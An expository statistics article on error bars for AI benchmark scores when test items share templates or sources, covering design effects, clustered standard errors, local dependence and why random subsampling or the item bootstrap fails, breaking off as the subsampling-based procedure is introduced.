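# Subsampling-based confidence intervals for AI benchmark scores when the dependence between test items is unknown

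## What an error bar on a benchmark score assumes

A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks, called items, used to measure what an AI system can do. The system usually scores 1 on an item for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its benchmark score is the average over all items. A different collection of similar items would have produced a somewhat different average, so careful evaluators report an error bar, for instance 70% plus or minus 3 points. The usual formula for that error bar assumes that the items are independent. In many benchmarks they are not, because the makers write dozens of items from one template, ask several questions about one passage, or take many tasks from one code repository. A system that passes one item from such a source tends to pass the others too, so the formula gives an error bar that is too short.

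The standard correction for dependence between test items requires a list of which items belong together. The econometricians Kyungchul Song and Michael Leung have worked on the case where no list is available. As Kojevnikov and Song (2021) recount in *Some Impossibility Results for Inference With Cluster Dependence with Large Clusters*, Song proposed a method in 2016 that uses random subsamples of the data, and Leung gave general conditions in 2021 under which it produces valid inferences. Neither the method nor the conditions require knowing which observations depend on which. The value of such intervals depends on what the ordinary error bar assumes.

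### The average, its target and its interval

Let a benchmark have $n$ items, with $s_i$ the score on item $i$, so that the average score is $\bar s = (s_1 + \dots + s_n)/n$. Most leaderboard readers care about the items as examples of something wider, such as grade-school arithmetic or the repair of Python code. The target population is this wider set of possible items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes the items are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions and uses $\bar s$ to estimate that population's mean, $\mu$.

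The standard error of $\bar s$ is the standard deviation that the average would show if someone built the benchmark again and again, with fresh items each time. When the items are independent, an evaluator can estimate it from a single benchmark:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

For scores of 0 and 1, the naive standard error is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. It is called naive because it assumes that the scores are independent, and it is correct when they are. The 95% interval is $\bar s \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent scores follows closely by the central limit theorem.

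Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains $\mu$. A valid 95% interval has 95% coverage. Coverage is a property of the procedure over many benchmarks, so nobody can tell from one interval whether it is 95% or 55%.

The standard error reflects chance in both the choice of benchmark items and the system's answers to them. Miller splits each score into the system's expected score on that item and the random variation in the particular answer it gave. Running the system several times on every item and averaging the scores reduces the variation from the answers, but not from the choice of items. Shared sources cause problems mostly through the choice of items.

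### Variances, covariances and the design effect

Without any assumption of independence, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(s_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j)\Big]$$

The covariance of two items is positive when the system tends to pass both or fail both. The naive standard error includes the variances but sets every covariance to zero. There are $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 999,000 covariances, counting each pair in both orders, so their sum can exceed the sum of the variances even when each is far too small to notice. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, similarly warn that for large groups, the error from ignoring the covariances may be large even when every one of them is very small.

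The sum becomes simple when the sources are alike. Suppose the benchmark has $G$ sources with $m$ items each, so that $n = Gm$. Every item has the same variance $\sigma^2$. Two items from the same source have correlation $\rho$, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, and two items from different sources have none. Each item then has $m-1$ partners from its own source, which makes $n(m-1)$ ordered pairs with a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Putting these into the formula gives

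$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in the last brackets is the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

the true variance of the average divided by the variance it would have with independent items. At $\rho = 0$ it equals 1 and the naive formula is right. At $\rho = 1$ it equals $m$: all the items from a source stand or fall together, and the benchmark contains only $G$ pieces of information, however many items it lists. Survey statisticians have used this factor since the 1960s for samples of households from a few districts, and economists know it as the Moulton factor.

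One way to picture $\rho$ is to give each source its own difficulty, a random amount that raises or lowers the scores of all its items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) models the scores this way, with $\tau^2$ for the variance of the shared amount. Any two items from one source then have covariance $\tau^2$, and $\rho$ is the share of the total score variance that lies between sources. With sources of unequal size $n_c$, the covariance part of the variance becomes $\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)\tau^2/n^2$. Each source's contribution grows roughly with the square of its size, so a few large sources can account for most of the error.

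### A running example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 20 generated from each of 50 templates. The system under test gets 70% right, and the intraclass correlation for items from the same template is 0.3.

The variance of a single item's score is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so the naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/1000}$, or 1.45 percentage points. An evaluator who doesn't know about the templates would report 70% plus or minus 2.8 points. But the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the true standard error is $1.45 \times \sqrt{6.7}$, or 3.75 points, and the benchmark is about as informative as 149 independent items.

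The reported interval extends only 0.76 true standard errors on either side of the average, and a normal variable falls that close to its mean about 55% of the time. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses the target in nearly half of all repetitions. An evaluator who knows the templates would instead report plus or minus 7.4 points. A rival system's score of 75% is clearly outside the short interval but well inside the long one.

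Less than 2% of the ordered pairs of items in this benchmark (19,000 of 999,000) share a template. The correlation between two items, averaged over all pairs, is below 0.006, but this still makes the variance of the score 6.7 times what it would be if the items were independent.

Increasing the number of items per template from 20 to 40 lowers the true standard error only from 3.75 to 3.65 points. Even with unlimited items it would stop at 3.55, because the benchmark would still sample only 50 template difficulties. At 40 items per template, the naive standard error drops to 1.02 points, so the naive interval understates the uncertainty even more, and its coverage falls from 55% to about 42%. Doubling the number of templates to 100, with 20 items each, would lower the true standard error to 2.65 points.

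*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports correlations both above and below 0.3. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school mathematics problems made by varying templates, a small mathematics model's scores had an intraclass correlation of about 0.74 within templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories, the typical value within repositories was about 0.04. Qiu also tested the design-effect correction on repeated draws of 100 problems from 10 GSM-Symbolic templates. The naive standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by the square root of the design effect gave 9.4, and the actual spread over the draws was 9.2. Naive intervals covered the target about half the time.

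### The clustered standard error and the list it needs

Nobody has to know $\rho$ in advance to correct the error bar. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists have used for decades:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{\{i,j\}\subset c} d_i\, d_j$$

Here $d_i = s_i - \bar s$ is the deviation of item $i$ from the average, and $c$ runs over the groups. The inner sum adds the product of the two deviations for each pair of different items in group $c$. It takes each pair once, and the factor 2 accounts for the two orders. A product is positive when the system did better than average on both items or worse than average on both, and negative when it did better on one and worse on the other. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives roughly the naive standard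 error. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation. Miller found that the correction can triple the standard error on real reading-comprehension data.

The clustered formula makes no assumption about the pattern of correlation within a group, so one template may produce near-copies and another only loosely related problems. Mandujano Reyes points out that the formula still estimates the right variance in that case, whereas a model with a single $\tau^2$ for all groups gives a pooled approximation. In simulations with 250 groups of 8 to 24 questions, Mandujano Reyes found that clustered standard errors averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on how strongly questions within a group were correlated.

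The formula does need the index $c$, which labels each item with its cluster. As MacKinnon and colleagues state the method, it assumes that observations in different clusters are independent and that the researcher knows which cluster each observation belongs to. Sometimes the clusters are easy to identify. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents act illegally under European Union law, expanded 60 original user requests into 600. Because the original behind each request was known, the paper grouped requests by original and applied Miller's formula.

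The more covariance wrong labels leave out, the more the clustered formula understates the standard error. Suppose someone had recorded each template in the running example as two templates of 10 items. The clustered formula would then capture about half of the covariance, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, and the 95% interval would cover about 85% of the time. Labels unrelated to the true templates would give roughly the naive standard error.

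A cautious evaluator also can't capture all the dependence by putting every item into one group. The deviations from the average add up to zero, so the sum of their squares and the products over all pairs is also zero. The formula would then give a standard error near zero, about 0.05 points in the running example, where the true standard error is 3.75.

The clustered standard error also requires many groups. It amounts to a sum of squares, one for each group's total deviation, so it is erratic when there are few groups. With the 50 templates of the running example, the estimate would typically be within about 10% of the true value. With five templates it could easily be off by a third, and clustered standard errors from few groups also tend to be too small. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) traces the original theory to work from the 1980s that assumes small clusters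 and a growing number of them. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026), which extends the method to accuracy and related measures, likewise assumes a growing number of independent clusters with a fixed upper limit on their size.

### How the list goes missing

In the plainest case, someone collects items from older tests, websites or textbooks, removes duplicates, shuffles the rest and publishes the questions and answers without a record of where each came from. MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, has no source labels, as Qiu notes. Qiu instead used its subject and difficulty labels, with their 35 combinations as groups. The design effect formula fitted quite well when each test draw took its problems from only 12 of the combinations. When every draw had the same mix of subjects and levels, the apparent clustering disappeared and naive intervals had 99% coverage.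 The clustering had reflected changes in the composition of the test, and the labels gave no information about which problems had a common origin.

In other benchmarks the grouping was unintentional, so nobody recorded it. A person who writes 200 math word problems reuses a handful of plots, and a language model that generates items may repeat a few patterns with different names and numbers.

Even good records of where items came from may group them at the wrong level. GSM-Symbolic labels each item with its template, but its 250 templates come from only 100 original questions, each used for two or three templates of different difficulty. Qiu's first analysis divided the templates, separately at each difficulty level, into a set for estimating the correlation and a set for checking the prediction. Of the roughly 35 original questions in the estimation set, between 28 and 37, depending on the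 split, also appeared in the checking set. When Qiu redid the analysis by original question, the results for single answers barely changed, but the estimated correlation for a measure that counts success in any of 16 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

Sources of dependence can also overlap so that no single grouping is right. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics questions, each in several languages, for 2,500 items in total. Miller groups the items by question. But a system that is weak in one language will do badly on many items in that language, and because each of these is in a different group, the formula treats every covariance between them as zero. Grouping by language instead would include those covariances, but it would omit the ones between translations of the same question and leave only about ten groups.

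MacKinnon and colleagues say reliable inference from clustered data is impossible unless the researcher knows the actual clustering structure, "at least to a good approximation". Many benchmarks don't meet this condition, and a method that works without cluster labels would be useful for them.

### Sampled sources and fixed sources

Even with a complete list of sources, we must choose which ones would vary if the evaluation were repeated, and the data do not determine that choice. The 3.75 points in the running example describe how much the average would vary if each repetition used 50 new templates. The error is smaller for someone who cares only about those 50 templates and would reuse them each time.

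In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that correlation of outcomes within groups is not enough reason to cluster standard errors. Many economists clustered whenever they saw such correlation, believing it could do no harm. Abadie and colleagues give the counterexample of a sample average. If a researcher draws units at random from the whole population, clustering is unnecessary, even though people in the same region resemble each other. The clustered standard error will be too large, possibly by a wide margin.

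The covariances in the variance formula describe how item scores vary together from one repetition to the next, so a correlation that appears in the data need not contribute to them. When every repetition includes the same templates, a hard template is hard every time. Its difficulty is part of the mean that the evaluator wants to estimate and adds no noise to the estimate.

In the 2017 draft of the paper, Abadie and colleagues illustrated the point with a simulation of a treatment effect. Their population had ten million units in 100 clusters. The treatment raised the outcome by one in half of the clusters and lowered it by one in the others, and each sample took 1% of the units at random. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true average effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors were about seven times as large, and their intervals covered it 100% of the time. If the 100 clusters had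 instead been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered errors would have been right and the ordinary ones wrong. Abadie and colleagues call both standard errors correct, "but for different estimands" (target quantities). The sample would look the same in either case, so choosing between them requires knowing how it was drawn.

When a benchmark contains only some of the sources in the population, $t$ out of $T$, the textbook variance formula that Qiu applies multiplies the between-source variance by $1 - t/T$. In one of Qiu's designs for SWE-bench, 40 tasks came from 8 of the 10 repositories that were large enough, so a fifth of the between-repository variance remained. The score varied slightly less than with 40 tasks picked at random from the full set.

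For the running example, with 20 items from each template and a large supply of possible items per template, the choice of target gives these results:

| Target population | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same 50 templates | 1.21 | ± 2.4 |
| Items from 100 templates, 50 of them in the benchmark | 2.79 | ± 5.5 |
| Items from a very large set of templates | 3.75 | ± 7.4 |

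The error in the first row is even smaller than the naive 1.45 points, because taking exactly 20 items from every template removes the chance that the benchmark contains too many easy templates. An even narrower target is performance on the 1,000 items themselves. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the items in the benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". For benchmark accuracy, the choice of items contributes no error, so the only error comes from random variation in the individual answers.

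People who quote a benchmark score as evidence of mathematical or programming ability are relying on the interpretation in the last row of the table, whether or not they say so, since nobody deploys a system to solve variations on 50 particular templates. The formula in that row assumes that the test makers drew their sources at random, but they usually chose convenient ones, such as 12 popular Python repositories. No standard error accounts for the difference between convenient sources and typical ones. The running example still treats its 50 templates as a random draw from a very large set, so the standard error that any method has to match is 3.75 points.

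## Why the average can be normal while its variance stays unknown

For an interval of the form $\bar s \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$, the average score must follow a normal curve over repeated benchmarks, or the factor 1.96 is wrong. The evaluator must also know how wide that curve is. With independent items, the central limit theorem gives the shape and the naive formula gives the width. If each item depends on only a few others, the average stays close to normal, whichever items those are. But the width varies with the strength and extent of the dependence, and a shuffled list of right and wrong answers contains no information about either.

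### Three definitions of local dependence

Dependence is local when each item depends strongly on only a few others. One way to make this precise is to draw a graph with one point per item and an edge between any two items that may depend on each other. The graph is a dependency graph if any two sets of items with no edge between them are independent. Lee and Song (2017), in *Stable Limit Theorems for Empirical Processes under Conditional Neighborhood Dependence*, credit the idea to the statistician Charles Stein, who used it in 1972. An item's degree is its number of edges. In this version, dependence is local when the maximum degree $d$ is small compared with $n$.

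In the running example of 50 templates with 20 items each, every item has edges to the other 19 from its template, so $d = 19$. Unlike a list of groups, a graph can also represent overlapping sources of dependence. MGSM has 250 questions, each in ten languages, so each item has edges to its nine translations and to the 249 other questions in its language. Each item's degree is therefore 258, about a tenth of the benchmark, so the dependence is hardly local.

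The definition refers to sets of items because independence between pairs is too weak to guarantee a normal limit. Janisch and Lehéricy (2023), in *Berry–Esseen-type estimates for random variables with a sparse dependency graph*, cite a sequence of variables in which every pair is independent but the standardised sum does not approach a normal distribution. For any fixed $m$, this can happen even when every $m$ of the variables are independent.

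A dependency graph is also strict, because it requires items with no edge between them to be exactly independent. *Limit Theorems for Network Dependent Random Variables* (Kojevnikov, Marmer and Song, 2019) relaxes this requirement by letting dependence fade as the number of steps between two points in a network grows. That would suit questions written from successive chapters of a textbook, where chapters overlap less the further apart they are.

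In *Ordering-Free Inference from Locally Dependent Data*, Song (2018) measures how local the dependence is without using a graph or an ordering of the items. Each random pick of $k$ items is split into two parts that are as nearly independent as possible. The remaining dependence is the largest correlation between a function of the scores in one part and a function of the scores in the other, where both functions come from a fixed set of polynomials. The coefficient $\lambda_n(k)$ is the average of this correlation over all random picks. Shuffling the items doesn't change it. A pick contributes zero if any of its $k$ items is independent of the rest.

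When the items have a dependency graph with maximum degree $d$, Song's Lemma 2.1 states that for large enough $n$

$$\lambda_n(k) \le C_k \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{k-1},$$

where $C_k$ depends only on $k$. The power comes from counting. A pick contributes only if its items hang together in the graph, so each item after the first must be a neighbour of one already chosen, and the chance of that is of order $d/n$ each time. In the running example, two random items share a template with probability 1.9%. Three do so about once in 2,900 picks, and four about once in 171,000.

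For two items with scores of 0 or 1, the recorded dependence is simply the absolute value of their correlation. So $\lambda_n(2)$ in the running example is $0.019 \times 0.3$, or 0.0057, the average correlation over all pairs. This ties the coefficient to the design effect $D$. With equal variances, $D$ equals one plus $n-1$ times the average correlation, and therefore

$$D \le 1 + (n-1)\,\lambda_n(2),$$

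with equality when no correlation is negative. The right-hand side is 6.7 in the running example. If the degree stays bounded as the benchmark grows, Song's lemma keeps $n\lambda_n(2)$ bounded, and hence the design effect too.

The main condition in Leung (2020), *Dependence-Robust Inference Using Resampled Statistics*, is root-n consistency, which means that the typical size of $\sqrt n\,(\bar s - \mu)$ stays bounded as $n$ grows. The variance of this quantity is $\sigma^2 D$, so a bounded design effect $D$ is enough. The condition doesn't involve a graph or require the average to be normal. It allows dependence that fades with distance, or a single cluster containing all the items if the dependence inside it is weak. Positive and negative correlations may also cancel in the average, whereas Song's coefficient uses the absolute size of both.

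Leung notes that root-n consistency fails for large clusters of strongly dependent observations. Whether it holds for a given benchmark depends on how we imagine the benchmark growing. If the running example grows by adding templates of 20 items, $D$ stays at 6.7 and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If it grows by adding items to the same 50 templates, $D$ rises without limit and the standard error never falls below 3.55 points. An intermediate case is $\sqrt n$ templates of $\sqrt n$ items, where the error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Leung's method can be adjusted to such a rate by drawing fewer items, but only if the analyst knows the rate. A benchmark of 1,000 items has only one size, so the analyst has to infer the rate from an assumption about how the benchmark was made. Root-n consistency also restricts only how the error changes as $n$ grows, so a constant design effect of 67 satisfies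 it as well as one of 6.7.

### How close the average is to normal

The error of one item is $X_i = s_i - \mu$, the sum of these errors is $S$, and the variance of $S$ is $v^2 = n\sigma^2 D$. The standardised sum $W = S/v$ has mean zero and variance one. Its distance from normal is usually measured by the largest gap, over all $z$, between $P(W \le z)$ and the normal probability $\Phi(z)$. For independent items, the Berry–Esseen theorem from the 1940s bounds this gap by a constant divided by $\sqrt n$.

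The classical proof uses Fourier transforms, because the transform of a sum of independent variables is the product of their transforms. Dependence breaks the product rule, and many later results use a method that Stein published in 1972 instead. A standard normal $W$ satisfies

$$E[W f(W)] = E[f'(W)]$$

for every well-behaved function $f$, and no other distribution does. Stein's method measures how far the two sides are apart for the sum at hand and converts the difference into a distance from normal.

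To see why local dependence makes the two sides nearly equal, take one item $i$ and let $Y_i$ be the sum of the errors over $i$ and its neighbours in the graph. The rest of the sum, $S - Y_i$, is independent of $X_i$. Since $X_i$ has mean zero, $E[X_i f((S-Y_i)/v)] = 0$. We can subtract this zero without changing anything:

$$E[X_i f(W)] = E\Big[X_i\Big(f\big(\tfrac{S}{v}\big) - f\big(\tfrac{S-Y_i}{v}\big)\Big)\Big] \approx \frac{1}{v}\,E[X_i Y_i f'(W)].$$

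Summing over all items and dividing by $v$ gives $E[Wf(W)] \approx E[(\sum_i X_iY_i/v^2) f'(W)]$. The expected value of $\sum_i X_i Y_i$ is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances that can differ from zero, which equals $v^2$. So the right-hand side is close to $E[f'(W)]$, as it would be for a normal variable. The argument requires small neighbourhoods to exist, but we don't need to know which items are in them.

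The degree enters through the two approximations. Replacing a difference of $f$ by its slope leaves a remainder with products of three errors from one neighbourhood. There are about $nd^2$ of these, each divided by $v^3$. The sum $\sum_i X_iY_i$ also fluctuates around its expected value. It has about $nd$ terms, each of which depends on about $d^2$ others, so its standard deviation is of order $\sqrt{nd^3}$, divided by $v^2$. These are the two terms in the bound of Cai, Shao and Zhang (2026), in *Refined Berry-Esseen bounds under local dependence*:

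$$\sup_z |P(W \le z) - \Phi(z)| \;\le\; C\left[\frac{d^2 \sum_i \|X_i\|_4^3}{v^3} + \frac{d^{3/2}\big(\sum_i \|X_i\|_4^4\big)^{1/2}}{v^2}\right]$$

Here $\|X_i\|_4$ is the fourth root of $E[X_i^4]$, which is at most 1 for scores between 0 and 1, and $C$ is a fixed number. If neighbours are strongly and positively correlated, $v^2$ is of order $nd$ and both terms are of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. We would expect the same accuracy from $n/d$ independent observations, or roughly one per source. If neighbours are almost uncorrelated, $v^2$ is of order $n$ and the bound is worse, of order $d^2/\sqrt n$.

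Pierre Baldi and Yosef Rinott published the first bounds of this kind for dependency graphs in 1989. Chen and Shao (2004), in *Normal Approximation under Local Dependence*, proved a bound with the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate as for independent variables when the degree is fixed. For scores with finite third moments, however, their bound includes a factor of $d^{10}$, which is about six trillion at $d = 19$. Cai and colleagues say such bounds are loose because they use the neighbourhoods of whole neighbourhoods. In MGSM, the neighbours of any item's neighbours make up all 2,500 items. The 2026 bound uses only the neighbourhoods of pairs, which contain at most 508 items in MGSM. Janisch and Lehéricy had already used Fourier transforms to reduce the factor to $(d+1)^2$ for scores in a fixed range. Benchmark scores have a fixed range, so they gain little from the 2026 bound's weaker moment condition.

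None of these bounds is a practical guarantee for a benchmark of ordinary size. With its explicit constants, Janisch and Lehéricy's main bound is about 57 for the running example, although the gap can never exceed 1. The bound would fall below 1 only with more than three million items. Using the templates gives a better bound. The average score is the mean of 50 independent template averages, so the classical theorem, with the constant of 0.5583 that Janisch and Lehéricy quote, puts the gap below 0.21. If template difficulty varies smoothly, the real gap is probably around 0.01. The gap is the same whether or not the evaluator knows about the templates, because the average score doesn't depend on that knowledge.

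The main threat to normality is a single source that contributes most of the variance. Janisch and Lehéricy give an example in which $n^{2/3}$ of the $n$ variables are copies of one coin toss, worth plus or minus 1, and the others are independent tosses. With 1,000 variables, the 100 copies contribute 92% of the variance of the sum. The distribution of the sum has two humps, centred at $+100$ and $-100$, each with a standard deviation of 30. The problem gets worse as $n$ grows, even though the share of variables that are copies shrinks towards zero. When only a few items have very many neighbours, Lee and Song recover a normal approximation by conditioning on those items, which means treating their scores as fixed. The approximation then describes only the remaining variation.

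### Averages over pairs

The missing covariances belong to pairs of items, so we also need averages over pairs. A U-statistic is the average of some symmetric function $h$ over all pairs of observations:

$$U = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} h(s_i, s_j).$$

Wassily Hoeffding introduced U-statistics in 1948. The definition extends to groups of three or more observations. With $h(x,y) = (x-y)^2/2$, the U-statistic is the ordinary sample variance. With $h(x,y) = (x-\mu)(y-\mu)$, its expected value is the average covariance between two items, which the naive standard error leaves out.

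The terms of a U-statistic depend on each other even when the items do not, because many pairs share an item. Janisch and Lehéricy handle this with a second dependency graph whose points are the pairs. Two pairs are neighbours if they share an item or if an item of one is a neighbour of an item of the other. Each pair's neighbourhood then contains at most a fraction $4(d+1)/n$ of all pairs, which is 8% in the running example. The resulting bound is proportional to $\sqrt{4(d+1)/n}$ times a factor that grows when the variance of $U$ is small. It goes to zero if $d$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$ and the variance of $U$ shrinks no faster than $1/n$. Chen and Shao's earlier bound does not work here because the degree of the graph of pairs is far too high.

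Cai and colleagues apply their bound to a version that needs less computation, for very large sets of independent observations. An analyst splits the data at random into blocks, computes a U-statistic on each block, and averages the results. When this average is divided by its true standard deviation, they find an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ however many blocks there are.

The variance condition rules out the product $(x-\mu)(y-\mu)$. With independent items, the variance of the U-statistic for this product shrinks like $1/n^2$, and its distribution approaches a shifted chi-square, which is skewed, instead of a normal distribution. Song's test based on random pairs uses the same products, but its distribution is normal because the pairs are drawn at random.

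### Why the scores do not reveal the variance

Even when each variable depends on few others, sums with very different variances can all be close to normal. Consider 1,000 variables with variance 1, each depending on at most one other. Their sum has variance 1,000 if they are all independent and 2,000 if they come in 500 pairs of identical copies. Chen and Shao discuss a construction from 1974 in which most variables come in pairs that cancel exactly, so the sum's variance is only about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32. All three sums approach a normal distribution as the number of variables grows, although the third does so more slowly.

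An analyst can estimate the item variances without knowing anything about the dependence between items. But Song knows of no consistent way to estimate the sum of the covariances without knowing which pairs of items are nearly uncorrelated.

The obvious attempt is to add up the products of deviations over all pairs. Suppose first that we knew $\mu$. Then the products would have the right expected value, but

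$$\sum_{i \ne j} (s_i-\mu)(s_j-\mu) = S^2 - \sum_i (s_i - \mu)^2,$$

so all 999,000 products together tell us only the square of a single number, the total error $S$. When $S$ is normal, the standard deviation of $S^2$ is 1.41 times its mean, and a larger benchmark does nothing to reduce that ratio.

In practice $\mu$ is unknown and we must use the deviations from the sample mean, $d_i = s_i - \bar s$. Their sum is zero, which is also why the clustered formula fails when all items form one group:

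$$0 = \Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i d_i^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} d_i d_j .$$

Deviations from the sample average sum to zero, so their products over all ordered pairs of different items always add up to minus the sum of their squares. With 700 right answers out of 1,000, the squares add up to 210, so the estimate of total covariance is $-210$ whether the items are independent or come from 50 templates. The true total is 0 for the independent items and 1,197 for the items from templates.

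The data contain information about the covariances, but it cancels when the products for all pairs of items are added. In the running example, the products for pairs from the same template add up to about 1,170 on average, close to the true 1,197. The products for pairs from different templates add up to about $-1{,}380$, although their true covariances are all zero, because each is off by about $-0.0014$ on average and there are 980,000 of them. The covariance sum can be estimated only after someone has decided which pairs to leave out. The clustered standard error leaves out pairs from different groups.

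If each score is 0 or 1, the items are in random order and only the scores remain, then a result of 700 out of 1,000 is fully described by those two numbers. Independent items and items from 50 templates can both produce this result, so no calculation from the scores alone can tell them apart. This limit also applies to Song's and Leung's intervals, which therefore cannot work by estimating the design effect.

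By contrast, Kojevnikov and colleagues show how an evaluator who observes the network can estimate the variance. They add up products of deviations for pairs of observations close together in the network, leave out distant pairs, and prove that the result converges to the true variance under suitable conditions. In their simulations, the method works better when dependence extends less far. Cai and colleagues also prove normality for a sum divided by an estimate of its standard deviation, but the estimate uses the sums $Y_i$, which can't be computed without a list of each item's neighbours. Accuracy worsens by an extra factor of roughly $d/D$, which is about 3 in the running example.

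### Resampling that keeps neighbours together

Resampling seems to avoid the need for a variance formula, since it measures how much a statistic varies over many artificial data sets. Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, developed a general version called subsampling. The analyst recomputes the statistic on many subsets of $b$ observations, with $b$ much smaller than $n$, and records how the results scatter around the full-data value. This scatter, rescaled from size $b$ to size $n$, approximates the unknown distribution of the full-data error. The method assumes little more than that the rescaled error has some limiting distribution, which need not be normal.

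*On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling* (Politis, Romano and Wolf, 2001) distinguishes between independent observations and time series. When observations are independent, any subset of size $b$ is itself a sample from the same source as the full data, so an analyst may use all possible subsets of that size. For a time series of $n$ observations, the paper allows only the $n-b+1$ stretches of $b$ consecutive observations, because only these retain the dependence of the original. For example, thirty days picked at random from ten years of temperatures would look almost independent, whereas thirty consecutive days would show that warm days tend to follow warm days.

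The block bootstrap follows the same principle. Bradley Efron's original 1979 bootstrap draws $n$ single observations with replacement and recomputes the statistic. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, instead draws blocks of $l$ consecutive observations, where $l$ grows with $n$ but more slowly. For a simple average, Kunsch shows that the resulting variance estimate is equivalent to a weighted sum of estimated covariances. Pairs of observations further apart than the block length get no weight, so choosing $l$ also means choosing which pairs to leave out.

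In the running example, the standard error that subsampling gives depends heavily on the order of the items. If the file lists them template by template, a stretch of 100 consecutive items contains four or five complete templates, and subsampling with such stretches gives a standard error of about 3.4 points on average, reasonably close to the true 3.75. If someone shuffles the file, the same procedure with the same scores gives about 1.4 points.

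If a benchmark has overlapping sources of dependence, there may be no order in which only nearby items are dependent. For example, no list of the MGSM items can keep together both the translations of each question and the questions in each language. More generally, Janisch and Lehéricy note that variables with a low-degree dependency graph cannot always be ordered this way. Leung points out that all these methods resample in a way that imitates the dependence of the data, so the analyst has to know what that dependence is.

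### What random subsets and the item bootstrap measure

An evaluator without labels might still try subsampling with random subsets, hoping that some of the dependence shows up in their scatter. It does not, and we can calculate exactly what does. Hold the $n$ scores fixed and draw $b$ different items at random. A single draw has mean $\bar s$ and variance

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 .$$

Two draws have a slightly negative covariance, because the second cannot repeat the first. By the zero-sum identity, the average product of deviations over all pairs of different items is $-w/(n-1)$. The variance of the subset's mean, given the data, is therefore

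$$\frac{1}{b^2}\Big[b\,w - b(b-1)\frac{w}{n-1}\Big] = \frac{w}{b}\cdot\frac{n-b}{n-1} = \frac{s^2}{b}\Big(1-\frac{b}{n}\Big),$$

where $s^2 = \sum_i d_i^2/(n-1)$ is the usual sample variance. To turn this into a variance for the full benchmark, we multiply by $b/n$ for the difference in size and divide by $1-b/n$ for the overlap between the subset and the full data. The result is $s^2/n$, the square of the naive standard error. It is the same for every subset size and every pattern of dependence.

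In the running example, the means of 100-item subsets have a standard deviation of 4.35 points around 70%. Rescaling this gives 1.45 points, which is the naive standard error from the formula, but the true standard error is 3.75 points.

The item-level bootstrap gives almost the same standard error as the naive formula. It draws $n$ items with replacement, and given the data those draws are independent, so the variance of the resampled mean is $w/n$, or $(n-1)/n$ times the square of the naive standard error. When scores are 0 or 1, the number of right answers in each resample has a binomial distribution, with 1,000 trials and success probability 0.7 in the running example. The resulting 95% interval is about 70% plus or minus 2.8 points, and running a million resamples instead of a thousand only approximates that interval more closely. An evaluator who knows the templates can instead draw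 50 whole templates with replacement, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points on average.

Random subsets miss the dependence because every subset comes from the same benchmark. If the 50 templates happen to be easy, $\bar s$ is too high, and the subset means scatter around that value. Over repeated benchmarks, the mean of a random subset of 100 items has a standard deviation of 5.7 points around $\mu$. Scatter around $\bar s$, which the evaluator can observe, accounts for 57% of the variance. The other 43% is the error of $\bar s$ itself, which does not appear in the scatter because all the subsets share it.

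The shared part matters less in smaller subsets. Two random items rarely have the same template, so the design effect of a random subset of size $b$ is about $1 + 0.0057(b-1)$. This is 1.05 for ten items, 1.56 for 100, and 6.7 for the whole benchmark of 1,000, so the naive formula is nearly right for the average of ten random items but badly wrong for the average of all 1,000.

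## Intervals from the mean of a small random subsample

A few dozen randomly chosen items are nearly independent, so an evaluator can build the interval around their average instead of the average of the whole benchmark. Song proposed this for data collected by a web crawler, where it is hard to tell afterwards which observations depend on each other. Benchmarks assembled from web pages have the same problem.

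Ordinary subsampling uses the subsets to estimate the reference distribution, which shows how far the full-data average is likely to be from the truth. Song's method instead computes the statistic itself from the random subset. Its reference distribution comes from the random draw, which the analyst carried out and fully understands, so the subset doesn't have to reproduce the dependence between test items.

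### The procedure

Leung gives the simplest version, based on what he calls the mean-type statistic:

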